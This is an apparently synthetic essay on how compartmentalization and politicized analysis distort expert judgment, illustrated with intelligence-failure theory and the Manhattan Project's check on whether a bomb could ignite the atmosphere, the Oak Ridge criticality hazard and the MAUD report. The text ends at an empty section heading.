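# Intelligence failures from compartmentalization and politicized analysis, and what they imply for classified AI projects

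## How secrecy and power can distort expert judgment

Intelligence services occasionally get an important question badly wrong even though their own files held enough information to do better. Two common explanations are compartmentalization and politicization. Compartmentalization means dividing secret information so that people see only what someone has decided their task requires. Politicization means slanting analysis toward what leaders want to hear, whoever does it. Physicists in a secret weapons programme work under the same rules and the same kind of superiors when they judge whether a device is safe to test, as would researchers testing AI models inside a secret government project.

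### Raw reports and finished assessments

In intelligence work, collectors gather raw intelligence, such as agents' reports, intercepted calls and satellite photographs, and pass it on more or less as it came. Analysts then compare these pieces with one another and with newspapers and other open sources, decide how far to trust each, and write a finished assessment of what they think is going on. The most formal American assessment is the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by the US intelligence agencies on one question, in which individual agencies can record dissents.

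Officials can go wrong by relying on either raw intelligence or finished assessments. The political scientist Richard Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), mentions a Senate committee that deplored leaders' habit of seizing on the latest raw data, a habit that contributed to the US failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974. He also describes the opposite failure, in which officials disregarded warning signs because finished assessments played down the chance of war. A finished assessment supplies context that a single intercept lacks, but it also reflects its writers' assumptions.

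### Compartments and need-to-know

US rules sort secrets by the harm a leak would do. Under *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Barack Obama signed, officials mark information Confidential if they could reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". (Many close allies manage with two levels, as the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the American system, has noted in recommending that the government drop the lowest.)

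A security clearance alone does not give someone access to classified information. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, which means that someone in the executive branch has determined that they require the specific information for a lawful government task. This is hard to determine because the official who controls the information has to guess how useful it would be to a stranger working on a problem the official may know nothing about. The stranger also has to know enough to ask for it.

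The most sensitive material has a further layer of protection. *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US agencies, defines "sensitive compartmented information" as intelligence that concerns or derives from sources, methods or analytical processes and needs formal access controls. Another ODNI directive, *Controlled Access Programs*, divides each control system into compartments and sub-compartments, and access to the system does not automatically include access to the levels below. Some programmes use a "bigot list", which admits people by name or position. Others are "unacknowledged", which means that outsiders are not allowed to know they exist, and people cannot request access to a programme they have never heard of. A 1977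 CIA monograph guessed, while admitting that no exact count was possible, that codeword compartments might figure in up to half of the agency's working hours.

The case for compartments is strong. An agent whose name leaks may go to prison or die. A state that learns someone is reading its messages will change its codes, and the method will stop working. Any large service must also expect traitors, and compartments limit the damage each one can do, because a spy can hand over only what he can reach. In February 1994 the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA employee, on charges of conspiring to spy for Russia and the former Soviet Union (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case*, 1994). The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry into US intelligence, named Ames and three other spies in describing losses it called "formidable".

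Compartmentalization can also keep analysts and their readers from getting information they need. In a 1995 security manual, the Director of Central Intelligence, then the head of the US intelligence agencies, told writers of finished intelligence, including National Intelligence Estimates, to take special care when discussing the reliability of sources, in case they exposed compartmented secrets to readers without a need to know. A reader could therefore see a firm conclusion without being able to learn that it rested on one unreliable informant. Under the 2009 order, officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if combining them reveals a connection that the separate items do not. This is sensible for security, but it can make the compilation harder to share than the items in it.

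The same order forbids officials to classify information to hide error or prevent embarrassment, and directs them to choose the lower classification level when in significant doubt. But in November 2025, members of the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, spoke about how chronic overclassification slows the sharing of intelligence, according to the board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026).

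### What counts as a failure, and three ways to get there

Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, examines three tests that intelligence services have used to judge analysis: whether it met professional standards, whether it proved accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision maker. He finds none of them perfect. Even accuracy, which looks like the most solid of the three, can mislead. Betts passes on the story of a British Foreign Office man who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every prediction of war that reached him, and reputedly boasted, "I was only wrong twice." He was almost always right, but his advice was worthless on the two occasions that mattered. A correct warning can also look mistaken if the attacker sees that surprise is lost and calls off the attack.

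An intelligence failure can be defined as a serious gap between what was true and what a service judged, or what leaders took from its judgment, on a question that mattered to a decision. This definition leaves open whether anyone deserves blame. It covers three different causes: related evidence that no one brought together, judgment distorted by leaders' wishes, and ordinary error from ambiguous evidence and fixed assumptions.

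A hypothetical example shows how an organization can fail to combine its evidence even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose that in any given week the chance of an attack is 1%, and three offices each watch for a different clue. Each clue appears in half of the weeks before an attack and a tenth of quiet weeks, so it is five times as likely when an attack is coming. Once we know whether an attack is coming, seeing one clue doesn't change the chance of seeing the others. Out of 100,000 such weeks, 1,000 precede an attack.

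| Clues an analyst can see | Weeks before an attack with those clues | Quiet weeks with those clues | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet checked | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| One | 500 | 9,900 | about 5% |
| Two | 250 | 990 | about 20% |
| Three | 125 | 99 | about 56% |

In odds form, the same calculation starts at 1 to 99, and each clue multiplies the odds by 5. An office with one clue, reasoning perfectly, reaches 5 to 99, or about 5%, and probably does nothing. If the offices pooled all three clues, they would reach 125 to 99, or about 56%, and a government that believed that number would presumably put its forces on alert.

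The 56% estimate depends on the clues being independent. If all three came from the same informant under different code names, they would amount to one clue, and the right answer would still be about 5%. An analyst who isn't allowed to know where reports come from could easily count that clue three times and arrive at 56% by mistake. Compartmentalization can therefore create false confidence as well as hide warnings.

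Suppose instead that all three clues reach one desk, but everyone in the building knows that the prime minister has staked an election on peace. The analyst judges each clue to be only twice as likely to appear before an attack as otherwise, and each judgment is easy to defend on its own. The odds of an attack are then 8 to 99, or about 7%. Overt politicization is direct pressure on analysts through orders to change a judgment, threats, dismissals, or rewriting by superiors. Subtle politicization distorts analysis without an order, through known preferences, selective questions, uneven scrutiny, career incentives and self-censorship.

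Leaders are free to ignore intelligence, and many do, so it is a bit odd that they would pressure agencies to change their findings. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) offers an explanation from domestic politics, in which a leader committed to a controversial policy wants the agencies' public support because the public assumes that they know things nobody else does. On this account, secrecy is part of what makes an expert's agreement valuable to a leader. Rovner later argued in a piece for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) that the damage outlasts a single estimate, because pressure yields conclusions more certain than the evidence allows, and agencies are slow to revisit bold statements once they have committed to them. He also warned that analysts can let their own policy preferences into their work without pressure from above.

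Analysts can be wrong even without compartmentalization or political pressure. If the analyst has all three clues and is fully honest, but is convinced that the enemy would not dare, the starting chance might be one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred. The final estimate is then about 11%. That starting figure might even have been reasonable, given what anyone knew. A 2007 review in The American Interest of books by Betts and Richard Russell, another scholar of intelligence, credits both with seeing that mindsets are the root cause of most mistaken analyses. Rovner notes that the psychology is well established, and that people with strong views tend to reshape contrary information until it fits, or to ignore it.

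The three cases look alike from outside because each ends with a low estimate and a surprised government, but they need different remedies. Sharing information more widely would help the three separate offices, but not the analyst worried about the prime minister's reaction. Job protection could ease that analyst's worry, but it would not get evidence from one office to another. In real cases the causes also mix. An assumption that happens to suit the leadership is especially hard to classify, because the analyst who holds it may feel no pressure.

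### Why some failure is inevitable

Betts's 1978 article makes the standard argument against expecting too much from any reform. He held that evidence about an adversary's plans is ambiguous, so an agency cannot be certain of them however well it is organized, and that reforms decay over time. Because leaders often dismiss correct estimates, he saw intelligence failure as inseparable from policy failure. He attributed the major failures mainly to leaders' psychology and much less to analysts missing the relevant data.

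Betts then went through the usual remedies, among them worst-case analysis, central consolidation, and the devil's advocate (a person or unit assigned to argue against the prevailing assessment). He judged that each was either impractical, because leaders lack the time, or would create new problems while solving old ones. Assuming the worst, for instance, produces so many alarms that people stop listening to them. Giving rival experts equal standing before the leader strengthens wrong arguments along with right ones, and a leader who is not an expert will struggle to choose between them. Betts had experienced the shortage of time himself, since as a junior member of the National Security Council staff he never managed to read all the analyses relevant to his own work.

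The invented example partly supports Betts. Even with perfect sharing, 99 of the 224 weeks in which all three clues appear are quiet. A government that mobilizes every time will be wrong almost half the time, and one that waits for more evidence will sometimes wait too long. But the increase from 5% to 56% is still a large gain, and better organization would achieve it. Betts's argument implies that failures cannot be eliminated, although they could still be greatly reduced. It also concerns estimates over the long run, so it cannot settle whether a particular disaster was avoidable. His ranking of causes, which puts leaders' thinking ahead of missed data, is the part most open to challenge. It rests largely on surprise attacks and the Vietnam War, and may not apply when separate agencies held the decisive information.

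### The trouble with looking back

Anyone who studies failures already knows how they ended. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (CIA, 1999) describes experiments that measured how knowing an outcome affects judgment. In one, people read 150 words about the struggle between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Readers who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%. Those who had been told that the British won, but were supposed to judge from the description, put it at 57.2%. Over six such experiments, with 547 subjects, learning that an outcome had happened roughly doubled its apparent probability. Asking people to answer as if they did not know the outcome made little difference.

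Memory is distorted in the same way. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had 119 people estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's trips to Peking and Moscow in 1972, and later asked them to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84% remembered giving higher odds than they actually had for events they believed had happened. An analyst who says "I saw it coming" may therefore be sincere but mistaken, and an estimate written down at the time is far better evidence than a later interview.

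Most of these subjects were students. Heuer tried a small replication with intelligence analysts, and the results leaned the same way, though he conceded they were not clear-cut. He advised investigators to ask whether the opposite outcome, had it occurred, would have looked predictable from the same information. He doubted that much else would help. After reviewing later research, the National Academies were more hopeful that the right working conditions could counter the bias. They pointed to a procedure that had helped physicians make better use of what they knew.

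A second distortion, which no mental exercise removes, is that inquiries follow disasters. Thwarted attacks far outnumber successful ones but attract less attention, according to the US Army War College's War Room in its introduction to an interview with Betts. In the invented example, an investigator who arrives after an attack will find three clues in three offices and wonder how anyone could have missed them. No inquiry will have covered the 99 weeks in which the same three clues turned up and nothing happened.

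## The Manhattan Project's check on igniting the atmosphere, 1942 to 1946

In the summer of 1942, a few physicists working in secret for the US government asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. They correctly concluded that it could not. Since nothing went wrong, no inquiry collected the papers and questioned the witnesses while their memories were fresh. Historians rely mostly on recollections from years or decades later, and on one technical report that three of the physicists finished a year after the first bomb test.

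### Teller's question

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley that July to work out whether an atomic bomb was feasible. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) recounts the traditional story that they quickly decided it was and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb.

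An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. The hydrogen bomb would use fusion, in which light nuclei join. Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which in practice requires extreme heat. In 1941 the physicist Enrico Fermi had suggested that a fission explosion might be hot enough to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and Edward Teller had taken up the idea.

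At Berkeley, Teller pointed out that air might burn in the same way. Most of it is nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can also fuse and release energy. If fusion in one pocket of air heated the next pocket enough to start fusion there, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to get on a train. He went to see Arthur Compton, his superior, who ran the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and was a leading expert on how light and matter interact. Compton drove him to a holiday house on a lake in Michigan, where they could talk privately. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, report from Compton's memoir that the two men agreed they would need further experiments to confirm that the air was safe. (Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* puts the trip in July 1943, but Hans Bethe,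 who was at Berkeley, remembered it as part of the 1942 discussions.)

Bethe had worked out the main fusion reactions in the sun and later headed the theory division at Los Alamos. While Oppenheimer was away, he checked whether two nitrogen nuclei could overcome their mutual repulsion and react. He told the science writer John Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he found it "incredibly unlikely". In a 1982 interview that Nautilus quotes, Bethe said he had not believed the idea "from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. By his account, Teller agreed very quickly, and so did Oppenheimer on his return.

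Bethe gave this account 40 or 50 years later, so hindsight may have affected it. There is also some reason not to treat the Berkeley group's confidence as proof. Oppenheimer's August 1942 summary of the meeting was surprisingly optimistic about the hydrogen bomb, which took another decade to build. Bethe admitted to Horgan that they had all thought liquid deuterium might be very easy to ignite, and it turned out to be very difficult. For the question of igniting the atmosphere, that mistake was on the safe side because it made fusion look easier than it was.

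### The calculation in LA-602

At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, another of the Berkeley theorists. The publicly available version of the analysis is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller (Los Alamos report LA-602, August 1946). It compares how fast a region of very hot air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy. If the losses are greater at every temperature, the burning cannot sustain itself. Many of the numbers were uncertain, so the three physicists chose to exaggerate the danger wherever they were in doubt.

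Konopinski, Marvin and Teller focused on reactions between two nuclei of nitrogen-14, the common form, because oxygen, carbon and the rare gases have more stable nuclei and would yield comparatively little energy. Of the several ways two nitrogen-14 nuclei can react, the most energetic that seemed at all frequent produces a magnesium-24 nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 million electron volts (MeV). Complete merger into a single nucleus would release more, but it is rare, and much of its energy would leave as gamma rays that do not heat the air. They assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV.

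Next they needed the cross section, a measure of how readily two nuclei react, expressed as the area of a target. Nobody had measured it for nitrogen on nitrogen, so they used the geometrical area of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), and assumed that every collision within that area produced a reaction. In one version of the calculation, they applied this assumption at all energies, even though slow nuclei would nearly always bounce off each other. In the other, they reduced the cross section at low energies in line with the probability, worked out by George Gamow, that a nucleus tunnels through the electrical barrier.

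The rate of energy production for each nitrogen nucleus is then

P = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × Q

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre (about 4 × 10¹⁹ in ordinary air), σ is the cross section, v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, the angle brackets stand for an average over all the speeds present in a hot gas, and Q is 17.7 MeV. The half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. With σ fixed at 2 barns, P works out at about 0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond, if T is the temperature in MeV. Physicists often state very high temperatures as energies in this way, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 12 billion degrees. At 10 MeV, each nucleus would on average gain about 1.3 MeV every microsecond.

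Energy escapes mainly through the electrons. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons in collisions, and an electron that swerves past a nucleus gives off X-rays, a process called bremsstrahlung ("braking radiation"). Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry energy out of the hot region. Trapping them would not help the reaction much, because filling the space with radiation at such temperatures would take far more energy than the fusion could supply. The electrons remain much cooler than the nuclei, so they radiate less than they would if they were equally hot. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller allowed for this by finding, for each temperature of the nuclei, the electron temperature at which the electrons radiated energy as fast as they received it.

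They then divided the rate of loss by the rate of production and called the result the safety factor. When it is above 1, the hot air cools faster than fusion can heat it, and the reaction dies out. The safety factor was above 1 at every temperature they considered, but it fell rapidly as the air got hotter, a decline the three physicists called disquieting. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* quotes the abstract, which gives the lowest value as "only about 1.6", just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV.

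A safety factor of 1.6 means that the air would lose 16 units of energy for every 10 that fusion released. This figure came from a deliberately inflated rate of energy production. If it were a best estimate, the margin would be uncomfortably thin given what was at stake. If only half of the collisions led to a reaction, production would halve while the loss at that temperature stayed the same, so the safety factor would double to 3.2.

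### Why no bomb could get there

The safety factor of 1.6 also applies to air at more than 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946), in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article published five months before LA-602, estimated that the air or water around an atomic bomb reaches roughly 1 million degrees. It gets no hotter partly because the bomb's inert material, such as the firing mechanism and the neutron reflector, weighs many times more than the nuclear explosive and absorbs heat.

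The heated region has to be large as well as hot. Most of the energy from a nitrogen reaction starts out in the fast alpha particle. In a small region, the alpha particles escape before sharing their energy, and the region cools. LA-602 puts the minimum radius at about 57 metres for air at 10 MeV.

Heating that much air would take roughly the energy of 23,000 megatons of TNT, even without counting the electrons. A sphere of that size holds about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei, and at a temperature of 10 MeV each has an average energy of 15 MeV, for a total of 6 × 10³² MeV. The Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, released about 21 kilotons, so heating the air would need more than a million such bombs, even if none of their energy were wasted. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller estimated that at most about 1% of a fission bomb's energy would be available. They thought a hydrogen bomb could be more dangerous,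 because burning deuterium loses less of its energy to radiation inside the bomb. Even so, they estimated that a bomb able to reach the dangerous temperatures would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres, the volume of a cube 10 metres on each side.

Heating a large region would also make the gas lose energy in another way. X-rays leaving a large volume of hot gas are likely to collide with electrons and, on average, gain energy from them, which is the reverse of the effect for which Compton had won his Nobel Prize. The gas therefore loses energy faster than it would through bremsstrahlung alone. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated that even if a burning front started, these collisions would quench it within a distance that was short compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

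They also considered ordinary hydrogen, whose nuclei can react with nitrogen too. Air normally contains little hydrogen, but a bomb could raise clouds of steam from the sea. They found that neither this reaction nor further reactions by the products of nitrogen fusion would add enough energy to change their conclusion.

The paper's ending is less confident than its abstract, so an official who read only the abstract would have come away surer than the three physicists were. The abstract describes a chain reaction in air as impossible, but on the last page they wrote only that their arguments made it "unreasonable to expect" that the nitrogen reaction could spread. They left open a distant chance that a more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself. They added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination.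 Because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, they called further work "highly desirable".

### What the physicists had before Trinity

The Trinity test took place on 16 July 1945, thirteen months before the date on LA-602, so LA-602 alone cannot show what anyone had calculated by the time of the test.

The project's physicists had certainly done some of this work. Carr, a Los Alamos historian, credits Bethe and later Konopinski in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) with showing that ignition could not happen. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, though historians know it only from references to it. Bethe told Horgan that the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test, and that on the day he worried that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, might not work. David Hawkins, who wrote the project's technical history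 in 1947, recorded the same result as LA-602, that energy losses would exceed energy production at any temperature.

A letter from Teller to Fermi in October 1945 points slightly the other way. Teller wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risks had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions were "based at that time on longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller badly wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make the earlier test look riskier by comparison. Still, he had helped do the calculations, and he was writing three months after the test.

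His description of the evidence was fair. The physicists had some data on the energy losses but only theory for the fusion rate. Wiescher describes secret wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame that tested how electrons and radiation carry energy away, and says the results supported Compton's estimates. Fusion rates, however, could surprise even the best theorists. In 1943, a Purdue University group measured the reaction between deuterium and tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, and found a cross section so large that Bethe "for a time" refused to believe it, one of the experimenters recalled. Chadwick and colleagues report that a Los Alamos team measured the reaction at lower energies in 1945 and 1946 and found it a hundred times as likely as the reaction between two deuterium nuclei. The cause was a resonance, an energy at which the combined system happens to react very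 readily, and nobody could have known about it without measuring.

In his 1946 article, Bethe called the possibility that nitrogen had such a resonance the greatest danger in such estimates. He wrote that even a resonance of the greatest possible strength would leave the reaction many powers of ten short of a chain reaction. He also argued from the stars, which contain all the elements that are abundant in air and water and whose centres are at around 20 million degrees, much hotter than air near a bomb. If those elements reacted easily at such temperatures, the stars would already have used them up. A star can sustain a slow reaction because its radiation takes so long to escape, whereas heat from a small hot region in air or water escapes almost at once. Bethe conceded that the argument from the stars was only supplementary, since the temperatures inside them also came from theory.

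Bethe's article was about the bombs of 1946. He thought any conceivable improved bomb would also be safe, but insisted that a detailed new study would be "absolutely essential" before anyone tested one.

At the Trinity site, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would destroy the world. According to Carr, General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, was annoyed at first but later decided that the joke had calmed people's nerves. It may not have calmed James Conant, a chemist and one of the senior officials overseeing the work, who wrote that when the flash lasted longer than he expected, his immediate thought was that the atmosphere had ignited.

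### The measurements at Oak Ridge

The further work that LA-602 called for was done at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the weapons programme after the war, paid for a new cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. It started up in 1952, the year of the first hydrogen bomb test, and Alexander Zucker and his colleagues used it to fire nitrogen nuclei at nitrogen. Wiescher and Langanke report that the team found fusion to be less likely than the 2-barn assumption implied. In his other article, Wiescher says that Zucker confirmed Teller's estimates. The two statements are compatible if the 2 barns are read as a ceiling, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller intended.

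Zucker later noted that, for security reasons, nobody had directly told him and the other experimenters why those numbers mattered. Without knowing it, they were measuring the main unknown in a calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and they measured it correctly. A physicist who knew the purpose might have asked about other reactions or the assumptions behind the calculation, though the Oak Ridge programme did also cover oxygen and other nuclei.

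In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, more than 2,000 times as powerful as Trinity, and the air did not ignite. The physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood published a more general analysis in 1979. They found that no explosion could start a self-spreading reaction in the Earth's atmosphere or oceans. They calculated that starting one in the sea would require about twenty times as much deuterium as the water contains, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

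### "Three in a million"

The best-known number in the story comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. According to Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and the calculation gave a slightly lower figure.

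Compton's supposed limit was thus three in a million, and the estimate was just below it. Horgan changes the limit to one in three million, which is nine times smaller. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited Buck's number in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in an article warning that a nuclear explosion could still burn the air and the sea.

Bethe replied in the same journal that there had never been any such probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. He thought that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that Compton, who went on worrying about ignition after the war, had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. The Department of Energy asked the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory to look into Dudley's claims, and the director also answered that ignition was completely impossible.

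There are other reasons to distrust the figure. Nautilus points out that many of Compton's quotes in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. It is also hard to see what calculation could have produced three in a million. The method in LA-602 gives a ratio of energy loss to energy gain, and a ratio of 1.6 is not a probability. To get a probability from it, somebody would have had to estimate how likely the theory or the assumptions were to be badly wrong, and there is no sign that anyone did.

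Bethe's claim that igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible" similarly depends on the physics being right. There was excellent evidence for that physics by 1976, but less in July 1945. Teller's letter to Fermi suggests that Teller recognized this dependence.

Readers of Buck's article could not check any of this against LA-602, which was still classified. Nautilus says it remained so until 1973, while Wiescher and Langanke give the date as 1979. Dudley could have read it before he wrote only if the earlier date is right. Either way, the frightening number had been in print for at least fourteen years before the public could see the detailed calculation. Bethe's 1946 article had been available all along, but it gave conclusions and comparisons and left out most of the working.

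Even if Compton never used such a limit, it raises the question of how much risk of this kind anyone is entitled to run. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2000) considers this question while examining claims that new particle colliders were safe. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing all of them amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born since.

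## What secrecy did to safety judgments in the bomb programme, 1942 to 1954

Safety judgments made in secret can still be sound. The physicists who checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere worked in secret, in wartime, for a government that wanted the bomb and feared that Germany would build one first. They still took this far-fetched catastrophe seriously and got the answer right.

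Several things helped the project's scientists judge the risk that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Teller, who raised the worry, belonged to the group planning the bomb, so nobody had to clear him or explain the physics to him. Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Compton, who later wrote that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Theorists could also work on the question with pencil and paper, and where they lacked a measurement they chose a value that made ignition look easier. The philosopher Toby Ord is critical of how the project handled the worry, but in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) he grants that some scientific teams would simply have dismissed it.

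The physicists could also talk to one another. The Berkeley group met in the summer of 1942, before General Groves took charge that September and imposed his compartmentalization rules. The later calculations were done at Los Alamos, which was partly exempt from those rules. The check therefore shows what a secret project can do when its experts discuss their work freely, which they could not do in most of the Manhattan Project.

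### Groves's rules and the exception at Los Alamos

Groves wrote in his memoir that he made sure each member of the project understood his own part thoroughly, "that, and nothing more" (reprinted in Isegoria, 2025). According to *Here's your damned organization chart* (Seidel, 1993), scientists at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley knew only about their own work. Production workers at Oak Ridge, where plants separated the explosive isotope uranium-235 from natural uranium, did not know what it was for. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission (Nuclear Museum). He also avoided writing things down, because anything on paper "became a security hazard" (Voices of the Manhattan Project, *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 6*).

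Compartmentalization was reasonable for most of the workforce. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and Goldberg (1995) stresses in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' work as one critical component among many. A pipefitter generally didn't need to know about neutrons, though there turned out to be exceptions.

The scientists recruited for Los Alamos thought they needed to know about one another's work. Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, record that many had done other war research and were "vigorously opposed to compartmentalization". They expected unforeseeable problems, so they thought no official could decide in advance which chemist would need which physicist's result. The scientists and the army agreed to free discussion inside the laboratory in return for severe isolation from everyone outside it. This was partly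 why the laboratory was on a remote mesa. Oppenheimer, a civilian, took responsibility for security policy, which assured the scientists that the army would not control what they told each other.

In May 1943 the laboratory started a weekly colloquium at Bethe's suggestion, open to anyone on the staff with a scientific degree or equivalent training. Groves objected that it was a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that people who understood the work would better understand why they had to keep it secret. Groves allowed the meetings for morale but forbade discussion of other laboratories' work or of production schedules.

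His fear was justified. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about implosion, the method of detonating a plutonium bomb by compressing its core. Stricter compartmentalization might have left Fuchs with less to pass on.

Cutting Los Alamos off from the other sites also hampered its work. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned in April 1943, telling Oppenheimer that the policy meant doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". That summer, the estimates the laboratory received of when it would get its uranium and plutonium were so vague and contradictory that its governing board said it could not schedule the bomb work. Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit Oak Ridge until November.

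Even inside Los Alamos, young technicians ran calculations on IBM punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant, as Richard Feynman recounts in *Los Alamos From Below*. They had finished three problems in nine months when Feynman, then a young group leader, took over. Oppenheimer got special permission for him to tell them what they were calculating, and they solved nine problems in the next three months. Feynman credited the explanation, but he had also replaced a supervisor who had stopped supervising, and the group had learned to run several problems at once.

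### Uranium in water at Oak Ridge

Feynman also told the best-known story of secrecy endangering people inside the project. Staff at Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring the uranium-235 in their samples, and written instructions from Los Alamos did not help. The physicist Emilio Segrè asked to visit. The army refused at first, because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place, but he insisted. At the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium nitrate solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. When they said they would, he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

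Army officers had considered the danger of an accidental chain reaction. They knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, about 20 kilograms by Feynman's recollection, and that the plant would never hold that much purified material. They did not know that water slows neutrons down, and that slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235. Feynman said that a chain reaction in water needs less than a tenth as much, or even a hundredth, so 2 kilograms or perhaps 200 grams could be dangerous. An accident would not have caused an atomic explosion, but the burst of radiation could have killed anyone nearby.

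Oppenheimer told Segrè to inspect the whole Oak Ridge plant while two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe quantities of uranium. One group worked on solutions, and Feynman's worked on dry powder. Feynman then took the results to Oak Ridge and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium in one room but had missed more boxes on the other side of the wall. The plant could reduce the danger simply by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keeping the boxes apart.

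A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without the physics behind them. Feynman answered that nobody could follow the rules without understanding them. He added, as Oppenheimer had told him to, that Los Alamos could not "accept the responsibility" for the plant's safety unless the staff learned the physics. The colonel thought for five minutes, then let him explain. The plant's engineers began making their own calculations and redesigning the equipment.

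Feynman was famous for his storytelling, and he told this story many years later. The Nuclear Museum confirms the outline, that he helped Oak Ridge's engineers work out how to store material without an accidental chain reaction. But Dixon Callihan, who later ran such safety research at Oak Ridge, was more reassuring about K-25, the Oak Ridge plant that enriched uranium as a gas. In *Comments on the "Weinberg" Issue* (1985), he was "confident" that K-25's designers had recognized the danger early and had guarded against it as far as they knew how, though he cited no document. Both accounts could be true, since Feynman was describing people who handled solutions and powders.

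Teller already had the physics he needed to state his worry that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The Oak Ridge staff could not have asked about slow neutrons, because they had no reason to think neutrons mattered, and the physicists who knew about neutrons did not know how the staff were moving the bottles of uranium solution. Segrè discovered the danger of an accidental chain reaction while visiting the plant on other business.

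### The MAUD report

An earlier delay shows how much a secret programme can depend on one official. In 1941 the British MAUD committee sent the US government a report on its latest work towards an atomic bomb. American scientists badly needed it because, Ord writes, their programme had for two years considered only a uranium bomb that used slow neutrons. Such a bomb would fizzle, because the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had reacted. The British had realized that fast neutrons would solve the problem.

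Lyman Briggs, who headed the American uranium committee, filed the report away without showing it to the scientists. After five months Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to ask why nobody had replied. He told the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results, and both men pressed the case in Washington. Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had first urged the US government to act, later credited Oliphant for intervening.

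Ord, who relies on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, does not establish whether Briggs was guarding a secret or was merely slow. Either way, his inaction kept the Americans uninformed, because they could not read the results in a journal. The delay had no direct effect on safety. But a warning about a hazard could have gone unshared in the same way, and the people at risk might not have had someone like Oliphant to alert them.

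### Ord's objections to the atmospheric check

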